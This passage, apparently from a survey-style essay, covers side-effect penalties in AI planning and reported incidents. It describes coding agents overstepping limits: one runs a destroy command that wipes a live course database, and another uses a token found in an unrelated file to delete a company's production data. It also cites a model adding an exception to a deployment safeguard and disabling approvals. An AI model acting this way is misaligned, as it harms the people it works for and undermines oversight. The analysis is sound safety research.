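Counting blocked goals removes the need for a list of harms, but it requires a list of other agents and what they might want. In principle the list could contain every possible goal, but the planner would then have to look for a way to reach each one. With a shorter list, the planner doesn't account for any agent or goal left off it. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt the environment further to keep the listed goals reachable, and so block unlisted ones. They add that someone could use the same technique to restrict other agents on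 purpose.

They also describe the measure as somewhat myopic, because it looks only at what is possible right after the plan. Suppose the cook in the shared kitchen leaves one egg, and two roommates each want an egg for dinner. Either could still have it, so the count is zero, even though only one of them will get it.

The method also doesn't cover other agents that act while the plan is under way. If the raccoon needed to cross a cell while it was oily, cleaning the cell later wouldn't help, but the count wouldn't reflect this. A goal also counts as reachable even if the oil forces the beaver into a long detour, although Klassen and colleagues suggest a variant that would take such delays into account. Like the justification tests, the count misses any harm that no fact in the planning model represents.

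### Penalties for learning agents

Klassen and colleagues took inspiration from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty β·*d* from the task reward, where *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state and β sets the strength of the penalty. β should be large enough that the agent walks around a vase, but small enough that it still breaks eggs for an omelette.

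Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*c*, *x*), 0).

The sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S*, where *b* is the baseline state and *c* is the current one. *R*(*c*, *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in *x*, smaller the more steps it needs to get there, and 0 if it can't. Relative reachability grows with the number of states lost, whereas a simpler penalty for making the baseline unreachable would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

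*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which replaces the states with a set of extra reward functions. For each function, the agent estimates how much reward it could collect after taking an action and how much after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these estimates. The functions can be random. As few as five were enough to make the agent cautious in the paper's grid worlds, which suggests that being able to do one thing usually goes with being able to do others.

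Because the differences are absolute, the penalty applies when the agent gains ability as well as when it loses it. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that disables its off-switch can collect more of every reward than one that has shut down. A penalty on losses alone would not count that gain, nor would it apply to an agent that gained access it didn't need. The penalty must also cover enough future steps. A version that compared only the next step failed their off-switch test because the shutdown came later.

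Both penalties measure what the agent itself can do. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can still use an object it puts on a high shelf, but shorter agents can't.

### When the agent prevents other changes

Classical planning assumes that only the agent changes the world. When others act too, a penalty for change can give the agent a reason to stop them. If the animals moved during the drive, a truck that minimised changed facts would incur a smaller penalty by keeping the beaver where it was.

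Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They demonstrate it with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with the wrong baseline takes it off the belt on the way to its own goal. Other baselines avoid this but cause other problems.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was at the start | it takes the sushi away from the customer |
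| Inaction | the world if it had never acted | it earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped only its last action | it leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

The open door comes from a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), in which the agent gets extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. The paper also defines interference exactly, using a baseline policy that represents what the agent would do by default, such as nothing. There is an interference incentive if, with the reward for the current task removed, some other policy would earn more of the extra reward than the baseline does.

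The plain future-task reward creates such an incentive, because an agent that removes the sushi can still complete any future task that involves it. The remedy is to give credit for a task only to the extent that the agent could also have completed it by following the baseline. Suppose the agent needs *n* steps to complete a future task from its current state, and would need *n*′ steps if it had followed the baseline. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome, the credit is the smaller of γ*ⁿ* and γ*ⁿ*′, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success worth less. Removing the sushi lowers *n* but leaves *n*′ unchanged, so it earns no extra credit. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this change removes the incentive in deterministic worlds.

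In the experiments, an agent using the exact version of the method interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. An agent using a neural network to approximate the reward interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The approximation was less reliable at preventing side effects. In a puzzle with three boxes that the agent could push into irreversible positions, the agent using the approximation still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with three for an agent without any extra reward.

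The problem is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person who enters a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the person alone in that one case and keep the vase intact in the other nine, so it needs to know which case it is in. Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do this outside a simulator. Their baseline also runs from the start of the task, which again gives the agent a reason to return the rescued vase to the belt. They suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of for the rescue.

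### Bystanders and office assistants

Later work still uses these baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, measures its penalty against stepwise inaction. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) instead study grid worlds where an assistant moves boxes to help one user while a bystander pursues their own goals. The assistant learns to maximise the user's empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and the state of the world some steps later, or roughly how much difference the person's choices make.

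The bystander loses out if their empowerment is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. A more capable assistant didn't always cause the bystander a greater loss. Yang and colleagues argue that reachability can miss this kind of loss, because a state may remain reachable only through someone else's actions. But empowerment measures how much control a person has, not what they control, so it can stay the same when they lose one option and gain another, as Krakovna and colleagues described in 2020. The bystander in the experiments also followed a fixed policy, whereas a real person might adapt.

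According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied unwanted changes by language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. One such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, a program compared the agent's changes with a list of those the user had authorised. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent also included an unauthorised change. That figure includes 45 ambiguous tasks in which the agent should have asked a question first and the goal counted as met whatever it did. Without those tasks, the figure was 4.1 per cent.

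The benchmark measures whether the agent had permission to make a change, not whether the change did harm. Some violations were extra steps, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. A justification check would reject the comment, because the reply doesn't need it. In another kind of violation, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", two emails fit the description, and the agent sends one without asking which. A justification check could easily accept this, because the task requires forwarding an email. In a smaller test on three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but also lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points.

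## The Terraform command that destroyed a live course platform

The methods described so far work from a planning model, and the model can be wrong. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of a live course platform while it was supposed to be removing duplicates. The platform belonged to DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses, and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes the accident hour by hour in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which is the main evidence for it, including for what the agent wrote.

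### Terraform as a planner

Engineers use HashiCorp's program Terraform to set up servers, networks and databases on cloud services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). They write a configuration that lists the resources they want, and Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains, Terraform compares the two and proposes a plan of changes that would make the real resources match the configuration. Terraform makes these changes only after someone applies the plan.

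In planning terms, the configuration is the goal, the state file is the starting situation, and the proposed changes are the plan. If *C* is the set of resources in the configuration and *S* is the set in the state file, the main rules in HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* come down to

create *C* \ *S* and destroy *S* \ *C*.

Terraform also updates or replaces resources that are in both sets if their settings have changed. The goal of `terraform destroy` is instead an empty state, so its plan is to destroy everything in *S*.

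Neither rule mentions the resources that really exist. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the state file maps each label in the configuration to a real object, such as a server with a particular ID. By default, Terraform looks up every resource in the file before it plans, but no others. If a running database is missing from the file, Terraform will plan to create it again. Early prototypes used tags on the real resources instead of a state file, but HashiCorp gave this up because some resources and cloud providers don't support tags.

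### The evening of 26 February

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He added the site to the platform's Terraform setup anyway, because sharing a private network would save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

At about 10 pm Grigorev let the agent run Terraform's plan and apply commands. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With *S* empty, the plan was to create everything in *C*, including the platform that was already running. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why there were so many. The agent explained that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. He cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

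Every step of that plan would have passed even the strictest test, perfect justification. The configuration required each resource and the state file listed none of them, so removing any step would have made the plan fail to reach its goal. With the right state file, the steps that recreated the platform would have been useless.

Grigorev then told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one.

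After deleting some resources, the agent said it couldn't do the job this way and would run terraform destroy. It said that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than using AWS's tool. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent go ahead. But *S* now contained the course platform, and at about 11 pm the command removed the platform's database, private network, server cluster and load balancers.

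AWS had been backing up the database every night at 2 am. Grigorev could see the latest backup in a log, but he couldn't open it, and the list of snapshots was empty. He paid for faster support, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill, and the support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see. AWS restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. One recovered table held 1,943,200 rows.

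| Moment | What the planning model contained | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | No resources exist | The course platform was running |
| Clean-up with AWS's tool | A list of duplicates, which the agent had drawn up from AWS's records | Duplicates and the live platform existed side by side |
| Change of state file | The platform's resources, which Grigorev took to be the duplicates | The platform was running, as the file recorded |
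| terraform destroy | The command removes the duplicates | The command removed the platform |
| Search for backups | Backups outlast the database | AWS had deleted the backups too, but still had a snapshot that only its staff could see |

The older state file described the platform correctly, but the agent was mistaken about which resources the file covered. Since the file was older than the duplicates, it presumably didn't list them, and destroying everything in it would have left them in place. Deleting paper.tex was at least necessary for freeing disk space, but this command was the wrong step even for removing duplicates. A checker with information about which file Terraform was using could have rejected the command as useless, but one that relied on the agent's assumption would have accepted it, because using a single command to remove all the duplicates is a justified plan.

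### Wrong facts, missing effects and missing vocabulary

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and the goal didn't explicitly ask for. They specify the real world because an inaccurate model may not predict the change. They worry that programs will increasingly learn planning models from data. People who write a model and its goal together have to think about how the two fit, whereas someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know what the model contains. The paper lists six situations in which people may leave something important out of a goal. Most of the examples in this table come from the cases above.

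| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The model is accurate, but the person doesn't think of the side effect | A robot breaks a vase on its way across a room |
| The person misunderstands what the model's facts refer to | Grigorev takes the platform's state file for a list of duplicates |
| The person doesn't know all the facts the model can express | A user would like to protect backups, but doesn't know that the model has a term for them |
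| The model has no way to express the side effect | Boiling water warms the room, but Fink's kitchen model has no fact for the room's temperature |
| The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible | In the model, deleting a database never affects its backups |
| The person expects the system to use common sense | A user doesn't think it necessary to forbid injuring people |

Klassen and colleagues count the starting state as part of the model that must match the world, but a wrong starting state isn't on the list. Grigorev's first plan failed for this reason. The model had terms for all the resources, and creating a resource had the effect Terraform expected, but its facts about the starting state were wrong because the file was missing. Such errors are the easiest to fix, since a program or a person can check the world again before acting.

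Looking again before running the command would not have revealed the danger to the backups, because they were still there until it ran. The missing information was what the command would do to them. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups by default but keeps snapshots that a user has taken manually. Terraform's option for this has the same default, as GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* points out. GitLab's engineers wanted to change it so that they could recover if Terraform ever deleted a database by mistake. Grigorev writes that he hadn't expected the snapshots to disappear along with the database.

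Other harms involve things the model doesn't represent. HashiCorp says the state file holds each resource's identity, its dependencies and a stored copy of its settings. The file doesn't represent students' homework or whether another copy of it exists. Correcting the list of effects can't help until someone adds these facts, because an effect can only change a fact that the model includes. A user can't write a dont-disturb constraint for the homework either, because the model has no term for it.

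*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by seven properties. One of its main examples is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles.

| Property | What it describes | The loss of the course database |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Serious, but no danger to life |
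| Reversibility | Whether the agent or someone else can undo it | Reversible, with AWS's help |
| Avoidability | Whether the task can be done without it | Avoidable |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Rare |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | Certain, once the command ran with that state file |
| Observability | Whether the agent can observe it | Grigorev discovered it himself when the platform was down |
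| Exclusivity | Whether it prevents the agent from finishing the task | The command finished normally |

Saisubramanian and colleagues write that side effects that stop the task are easier to identify, and that most research concerns the ones that don't. They give three reasons an agent may not know about a side effect in advance: designers find side effects hard to foresee, the agent works in a different setting from the one where they tested it, or users differ in what they mind. Moving the Terraform work to a new computer without the state file changed the setting, even though the configuration and the platform stayed the same.

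### Two worlds with the same model

Suppose a colleague exports the course database every night to a computer outside AWS. Deleting the database would then be an inconvenience, but without the export it would be a disaster, because the students' work would exist nowhere else. The database has the same ID and settings either way, and the state file has no entry for the export, so the file and the plan to delete the database are identical in both cases. A checker that works only from the plan and the file must therefore reach the same verdict in both.

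The argument applies to any check. Let *m*(*w*) be the planning model that the checker has in world *w*, and let *V*(π, *M*) be its verdict on plan π under model *M*. If *m*(*w*₁) = *m*(*w*₂), then

*V*(π, *m*(*w*₁)) = *V*(π, *m*(*w*₂))

for every plan π and every test *V*, because a test that receives the same inputs gives the same result. This holds for dont-disturb constraints and for the count of blocked goals as well as for the justification tests. The deletion of paper.tex was different because the model recorded the loss and the tests ignored it, so a better test could have helped. No test can respond to a difference that is missing from its inputs, however clever it is or however long it runs.

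The checker can still reject the deletion whether or not an export exists, but it will then block the deletion even when it would have been harmless. Suppose deleting the database is worth *b* in either case, the harm without an export is *h*, and the probability that there is no export is *p*. Rejecting is better on average if *p*·*h* > *b*. But a model with no term for exports can't be used to estimate *p*, so someone has to supply an estimate, perhaps from experience of earlier accidents.

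The checker can also find out more, for example by asking colleagues whether they keep copies. Once the model includes their answer, the model differs between the two worlds, so the argument no longer applies to them. The argument still applies to every other difference the model leaves out.

### Was it the user's fault?

Grigorev writes that he had delegated Terraform's plan, apply and destroy commands to the agent and so removed the last safety layer. He also relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them. He had rejected the agent's advice to keep the projects separate, and following it would have kept the platform out of the new site's Terraform setup. In a Fortune report, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop and notes that users can set Claude Code to ask for permission before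 it takes certain actions.

The agent made mistakes too. Grigorev had told it to delete only the new duplicates, but after replacing the state file, it chose a command that deletes everything listed in that file. This was overreach, even though the agent used only access that Grigorev had given it. The agent that deleted the database of the company PocketOS, by contrast, used a credential it had found.

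Blaming Grigorev also doesn't settle whether checking for justification would have helped. He did check the destroy command informally, by reading the agent's reason, and he found it sound. The reason was sound given what he believed about the state file, but he allowed the command because that belief contained the same error as the plan.

Nobody reviewed a list of the planned deletions. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes terraform plan -destroy, which prints such a list without deleting anything. With the older state file in place, the list would have included the live database and network. Grigorev had stopped the first plan because its list was too long, so he might well have stopped this one too. The agent could also have used Terraform's -target option to limit the command to particular resources.

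But a reviewer could have missed the danger even with the list. Terraform had created the duplicates from the same configuration as the platform, so a duplicate would have the same label as the original and differ only in its ID. To tell them apart, the reviewer would have had to compare the IDs with AWS's records. The reviewer also couldn't have seen from the list that the backups were at risk without already knowing what AWS does with backups when a database is deleted.

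### Models written by language models

A program wrote Terraform's state file from its own records. Many other tasks have no such records, and researchers are testing whether language models can write planning models from ordinary descriptions. They usually use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for describing actions, starting states and goals to a planner.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, a June 2026 paper, reports that missing objects or incomplete starting facts can make a problem invalid or unsolvable, and that running a planner reliably exposes such failures. An error that leaves the problem solvable doesn't make the planner fail, so it can't be detected this way.

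Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, looked for errors that remain after thorough checks. They gave a language model the possible actions and an English description of a task, and the model had to write the starting state and the goal. Their program accepted the result only if a planner could solve it, a separate validator confirmed the plan, and a second call to a language model found no mismatch with the description. If a check failed, the model could try again, up to three attempts in all. The researchers then compared the results with reference versions and found that acceptance and agreement with the reference can diverge substantially. Further runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, because two versions can differ in form and mean the same thing. The researchers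 had a program that could test for this in only some of the domains.

Models also have difficulty writing the actions themselves. The benchmark *Text2World* (2025) checks whether standard programs can parse and validate each model-written description, and scores how well its preconditions and effects match a reference. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that even the strongest models score modestly on preconditions and effects unless they can correct their errors over several rounds. A description can closely resemble the correct one and still not work. In *Agent2World* (2025), descriptions that a model wrote in a single attempt scored 82.8 for textual similarity to the reference but only 45.5 for passing validation.

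In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested whether language models can find and repair existing errors. They used 12 domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with test plans, some that should work and some that should fail at a particular step. They compared the models with a conventional program that searches for the smallest set of repairs that satisfies every test. Recall is the share of the correct repairs that a method found, and F₁ combines recall with the share of its proposed repairs that were correct.

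| Method | Recall | F₁ | Test plans satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional repair program | 0.41 | 0.49 | All, by design |
| GLM 5.2 without the test plans | 0.83 | 0.87 | 82 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with the test plans | 0.83 | 0.82 | 92 per cent |

GLM 5.2 found twice as many of the correct repairs as the conventional program, probably because it could use clues in the names of actions and facts. But its repairs satisfied only 6 per cent of the tests in one domain, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that current open-weight models aren't reliable enough to make the repairs alone. The conventional program satisfied every test but made fewer than half of the correct repairs, so a planning model can pass every test and still give wrong answers about other plans. These figures come from one run per domain, with errors inserted at random. A language model's own errors may follow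 a different pattern.

### Planning with a model known to be incomplete

One remedy is to let the agent learn about side effects after people have put it to work. In a method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, from their own earlier research, the agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects. It receives feedback in the form of penalties, which grow with the severity of the effect, and learns to predict them. It then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected penalty among those that satisfy

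*V* ≥ *V*\* − δ,

where *V* is the expected reward for the task, *V*\* is the highest possible reward, and δ is how much reward the user is willing to give up. With δ at zero, the self-driving car would slow down for a puddle only if that cost it nothing. The agent doesn't need to represent wet pedestrians, as long as it can recognise the situations in which someone objects.

Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for safety-critical effects because it always puts the task first. Feedback can also be expensive, biased or late. Late feedback is the main problem when a loss is rare and serious, since the first feedback on `terraform destroy` would have been the deletion of the course database.

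Planners also leave out details on purpose, to work faster. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement that slides into the street 10 per cent of the time when it moves fast and 2 per cent when it moves slowly. Ignoring sliding speeds up planning, but the robot may then have to stop in the street and make a new plan. The paper's method uses a simple model in most situations and switches to the full one where the estimated chance of reaching a risky state is at least 25 per cent. The paper reports significantly less replanning in risky states, with no effect on running time, in 100 simulated trials each of electric car charging, a racetrack and a sailing problem. The method still needs a full model to switch to, and a person has to specify which states are risky.

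If nobody has a full model, the modeller can at least mark where the existing one may be wrong. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati have studied planning with models marked as incomplete. For example, an engineer who isn't sure whether deleting a database also deletes its backups can mark the loss of the backups as a possible effect. This gives two candidate models, one with the effect and one without. With *k* independent doubts there are 2ᵏ candidates, and a planner can prefer plans that work in as many of them as possible.

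If the goal is to remove the database and keep a copy of the data, a plan that only deletes the database works in just one of the two candidate models, the one where backups survive. A plan that first takes a manual snapshot works in both. The mark therefore gives a checker a reason to keep the snapshot step, which it would have removed as useless under a model where backups always survive. But the engineer has to suspect the effect before marking it, and Grigorev didn't suspect that deleting the database would also delete its backups.

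### Protections outside the model

Other protections work even when nobody foresaw the error. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night a program restores the latest one to a fresh database and runs a query to confirm that it works. He moved the state file to shared storage, so changing computers can no longer leave Terraform with an empty record. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews each plan and makes the changes himself. His account doesn't describe a second accident that tested these measures, but a backup that Terraform can't reach would survive another mistaken destroy command.

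AWS also offers deletion protection, which stops anyone from deleting a database until someone switches the protection off. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, it is on by default for databases created through AWS's web console. Grigorev, who had set up his infrastructure through Terraform, switched it on after the accident. The AWS page also advises anyone who has deleted a database by mistake to contact AWS at once, because recovery may be possible for up to six days.

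Terraform has a similar setting, prevent_destroy, which makes it reject any plan that would destroy the resource the setting protects. But if someone deletes the resource's entry from the configuration, this also removes the setting, and Terraform will destroy the resource. The error message, reproduced in HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle*, also includes instructions for continuing, either by disabling the setting or by narrowing the plan.

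In planning terms, both settings add a precondition to the deletion that the protection is off. An agent with enough access can meet it by adding a step that switches the protection off. Grigorev acknowledges that a command can remove his protections, but values them because they slow down an accidental deletion. The extra step would pass a justification check, because the deletion can't go ahead without it.

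## The coding agent that used a credential it found and deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle records. Nobody had given the agent the access it used. It found the credential in a file unrelated to its task, whereas the agent that destroyed the course platform two months earlier had used access that Grigorev gave it.

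### The deletion and the recovery

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. PocketOS was using the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup that engineers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

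A program needs a token, a string of characters that works like a password, to give Railway's servers a command. The agent searched for one and found it in the unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's servers deleted the live data within nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

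The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once the two men were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the recovery appeared complete and that its reporters had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

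Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create by default. Crane also believed the backups had disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the deletion already took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could undo it until then. The command the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

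### The agent's written explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as a statement on the record.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model asked about its actions generates an answer from the text available to it, which in this case probably included the session's history, the rules and the news that the deletion had been a disaster. The answer can be plausible without matching what led to the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating the details with caution because some of them come from the chatbot itself.

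Other evidence supports parts of the story. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine to delete a volume with live data, and Crane knew independently that nobody had asked for a deletion. But the main evidence that the agent believed the volume was only for staging is the agent's own account. Crane also states as fact that the agent was trying to clear the credential mismatch, though this is less certain than the command it sent. Anything the agent wrote before sending the command would be better evidence on both points, because the outcome couldn't have influenced it.

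In its explanation, the agent also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. It wrote that the deletion was far worse than the rule's examples, which is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose. But git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so a program that enforced the rule's wording would have allowed the deletion. Similarly, Weld and Etzioni's constraint on deleting files would let an agent empty a file.

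### The plan as causal links

If the agent's purpose was what Crane describes, its plan had three steps and five causal links.

| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| starting situation | a file contains a token | take the token |
| take the token | the agent holds a working token | delete the volume |
| starting situation | the volume exists | delete the volume |
| delete the volume | the mismatch is gone | finish the staging task |
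| finish the staging task | the task is done | goal |

The agent needs the token to delete the volume, and it needs to delete the volume to clear the mismatch that blocks the task. The plan fails if any step or group of steps is removed, so it is perfectly justified. If a checker asked why the agent needed a token for web domains, the links between these steps would give a complete answer.

The table describes the agent's planning model, which was wrong because the volume held live data. It is also unclear whether deleting the volume would have cleared the mismatch. If not, the fourth link is false too. The agent therefore both overreached and relied on a false model, and either could have happened without the other.

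| | The volume holds only test data | The volume holds live data |
|---|---|---|
| Crane has approved the deletion of a staging volume | Routine maintenance | A loss caused by a false model |
| Nobody has approved a deletion | Overreach with little lasting harm | The PocketOS incident |

If the agent had been right about the volume, it would still have overreached by using Crane's token, though Crane might never have noticed. Better information about the volume would have prevented the loss of the live data, but it wouldn't have given the agent a reason not to use the token.

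### What an agent can do and what it may do

A precondition in a STRIPS model is something that must be true for an action to be possible. Railway's servers applied the same kind of rule. Abdelwahab explains that when a caller identifies itself with a token and sends a command, the command runs. The token showed that the caller could delete the volume, but not that Crane wanted it deleted or had meant anyone to use the token for this.

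In state *s*, the actions available to an agent are

can(*s*) = {*a* : pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*}.

Let *M* be the set of actions that the person who set the task has authorised. The agent overreaches when it takes an action that is in can(*s*) but not in *M*. All the tests in Fink and Yang's spectrum use can(*s*), but their definitions don't include *M*, so each step of the plan would have received the same verdict whether Crane had authorised everything or nothing.

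Acquiring access passes these tests especially easily because it adds actions to can(*s*). If any later step uses one of the new actions, the acquisition has a causal link. The tests also don't measure how much access the agent gains beyond what it uses. Crane's token worked for everything in his Railway account. If a token allows a thousand operations and the plan needs one, that one is enough to justify taking the token under the tests. The other 999 are extra effects that no later step requires, so they don't change the result.

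A more capable model has no more authority than a less capable one unless someone extends it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The newer model may be able to add a few steps to its plan and get past a login screen that would stop the older one. Those steps would be justified within the plan, since the rest of it depends on them.

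In its explanation, the agent wrote that it should have asked Crane or found a solution that didn't destroy anything. If either would have worked, taking the token was not a landmark action. The removal tests don't check for such alternatives.

### Permission as a precondition

To make a checker reject the PocketOS plan on grounds of permission, a modeller could add a fact, may-delete(*v*), which is true when someone with authority over volume *v* has allowed the agent to delete it. The deletion then has three preconditions:

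pre(delete *v*) = {the agent holds a working token, *v* exists, may-delete(*v*)}.

Crane had given no such permission, so the plan is no longer valid. Taking the token needs a similar fact that states what the token may be used for. Crane had created the token for changing domains, so "the agent may use this token" would be too broad even for an agent with permission to manage his domains, because it would also allow other uses.

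In the original model, a program that removes useless steps would remove the step of asking Crane, just as it would remove the step of copying paper.tex to tape. Once may-delete(*v*) is a precondition of the deletion, asking Crane has a causal link to the deletion, so the program would keep it.

An agent still needs a rule for actions that nobody has mentioned. If it may do only what the user has listed, it has to stop whenever a task unexpectedly requires something else. If it may do anything the user hasn't forbidden, the user has to foresee every misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, attributes misbehaviour in coding partly to the models' tendency to assume that they may do anything that nobody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited.

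Permission facts can also be wrong for the same reasons as other facts. Suppose Crane had told the agent that it could delete any volume in the staging environment. A natural way to model this is to make may-delete(*v*) true whenever *v* belongs to staging. If the agent's model had wrongly listed the live volume as part of staging, it would also have included permission to delete that volume, and the checker would have accepted the deletion. A token that worked only in staging would have been safer, because Railway's servers would have checked the request against their own records instead of relying on the agent's model. Even this restriction might have failed if the two environments shared the volume, a possibility that the agent mentions in its explanation.

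The hardest part is deciding who can make may-delete(*v*) true. If Crane's consent makes it true, the agent can plan to ask him, which is what he would want. But as with AWS's deletion protection, an agent with enough access could meet the precondition without him, by editing the file that lists its permissions or turning off the setting that makes it ask.

OpenAI's system card describes two such steps from simulated coding work. In one, a user told GPT-6 Astra to deploy emergency changes to production from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so the model added an exception to the safeguard and tried again. In the other, a user asked it to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the results. The model gave the helper access to every available action in three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. The first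 change has an obvious causal link to the goal, because the deployment couldn't go ahead without it. A link check could also accept the second, since the helper needed some of those actions and had to work without someone there to approve each one.

A modeller could require permission to change permissions, but then someone has to decide who can grant that. The regress ends only when some permission is beyond the agent's reach. Let *R*(*s*) be all the states that the agent can bring about from *s* by its own actions, with nobody else doing anything. For a permission *p* that nobody has granted in *s*, the requirement is

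*p* ∉ *t* for every *t* in *R*(*s*).

The agent might gain access to the permission records in one step and change them in the next, so checking that no single action grants *p* isn't enough. A planner could treat "the agent has a permission that no person gave it" as an avoid condition and search for sequences of actions that lead to it. But the search covers only the actions in the planning model, so it would miss any way to access the records that the modeller didn't know about.

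Crane similarly wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. But an agent can type a name as easily as a person can, and an agent with access to Crane's mailbox could answer an email. A text message to a phone that the agent can't reach comes closer to meeting the requirement.

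If only a person can grant the permission, the agent can't count on getting it, so the plan has to become a policy, with one branch for yes and another for no or no answer. In the second branch, the agent must leave the volume alone and either try something else or report that it can't finish the task.

### How often agents go out of scope

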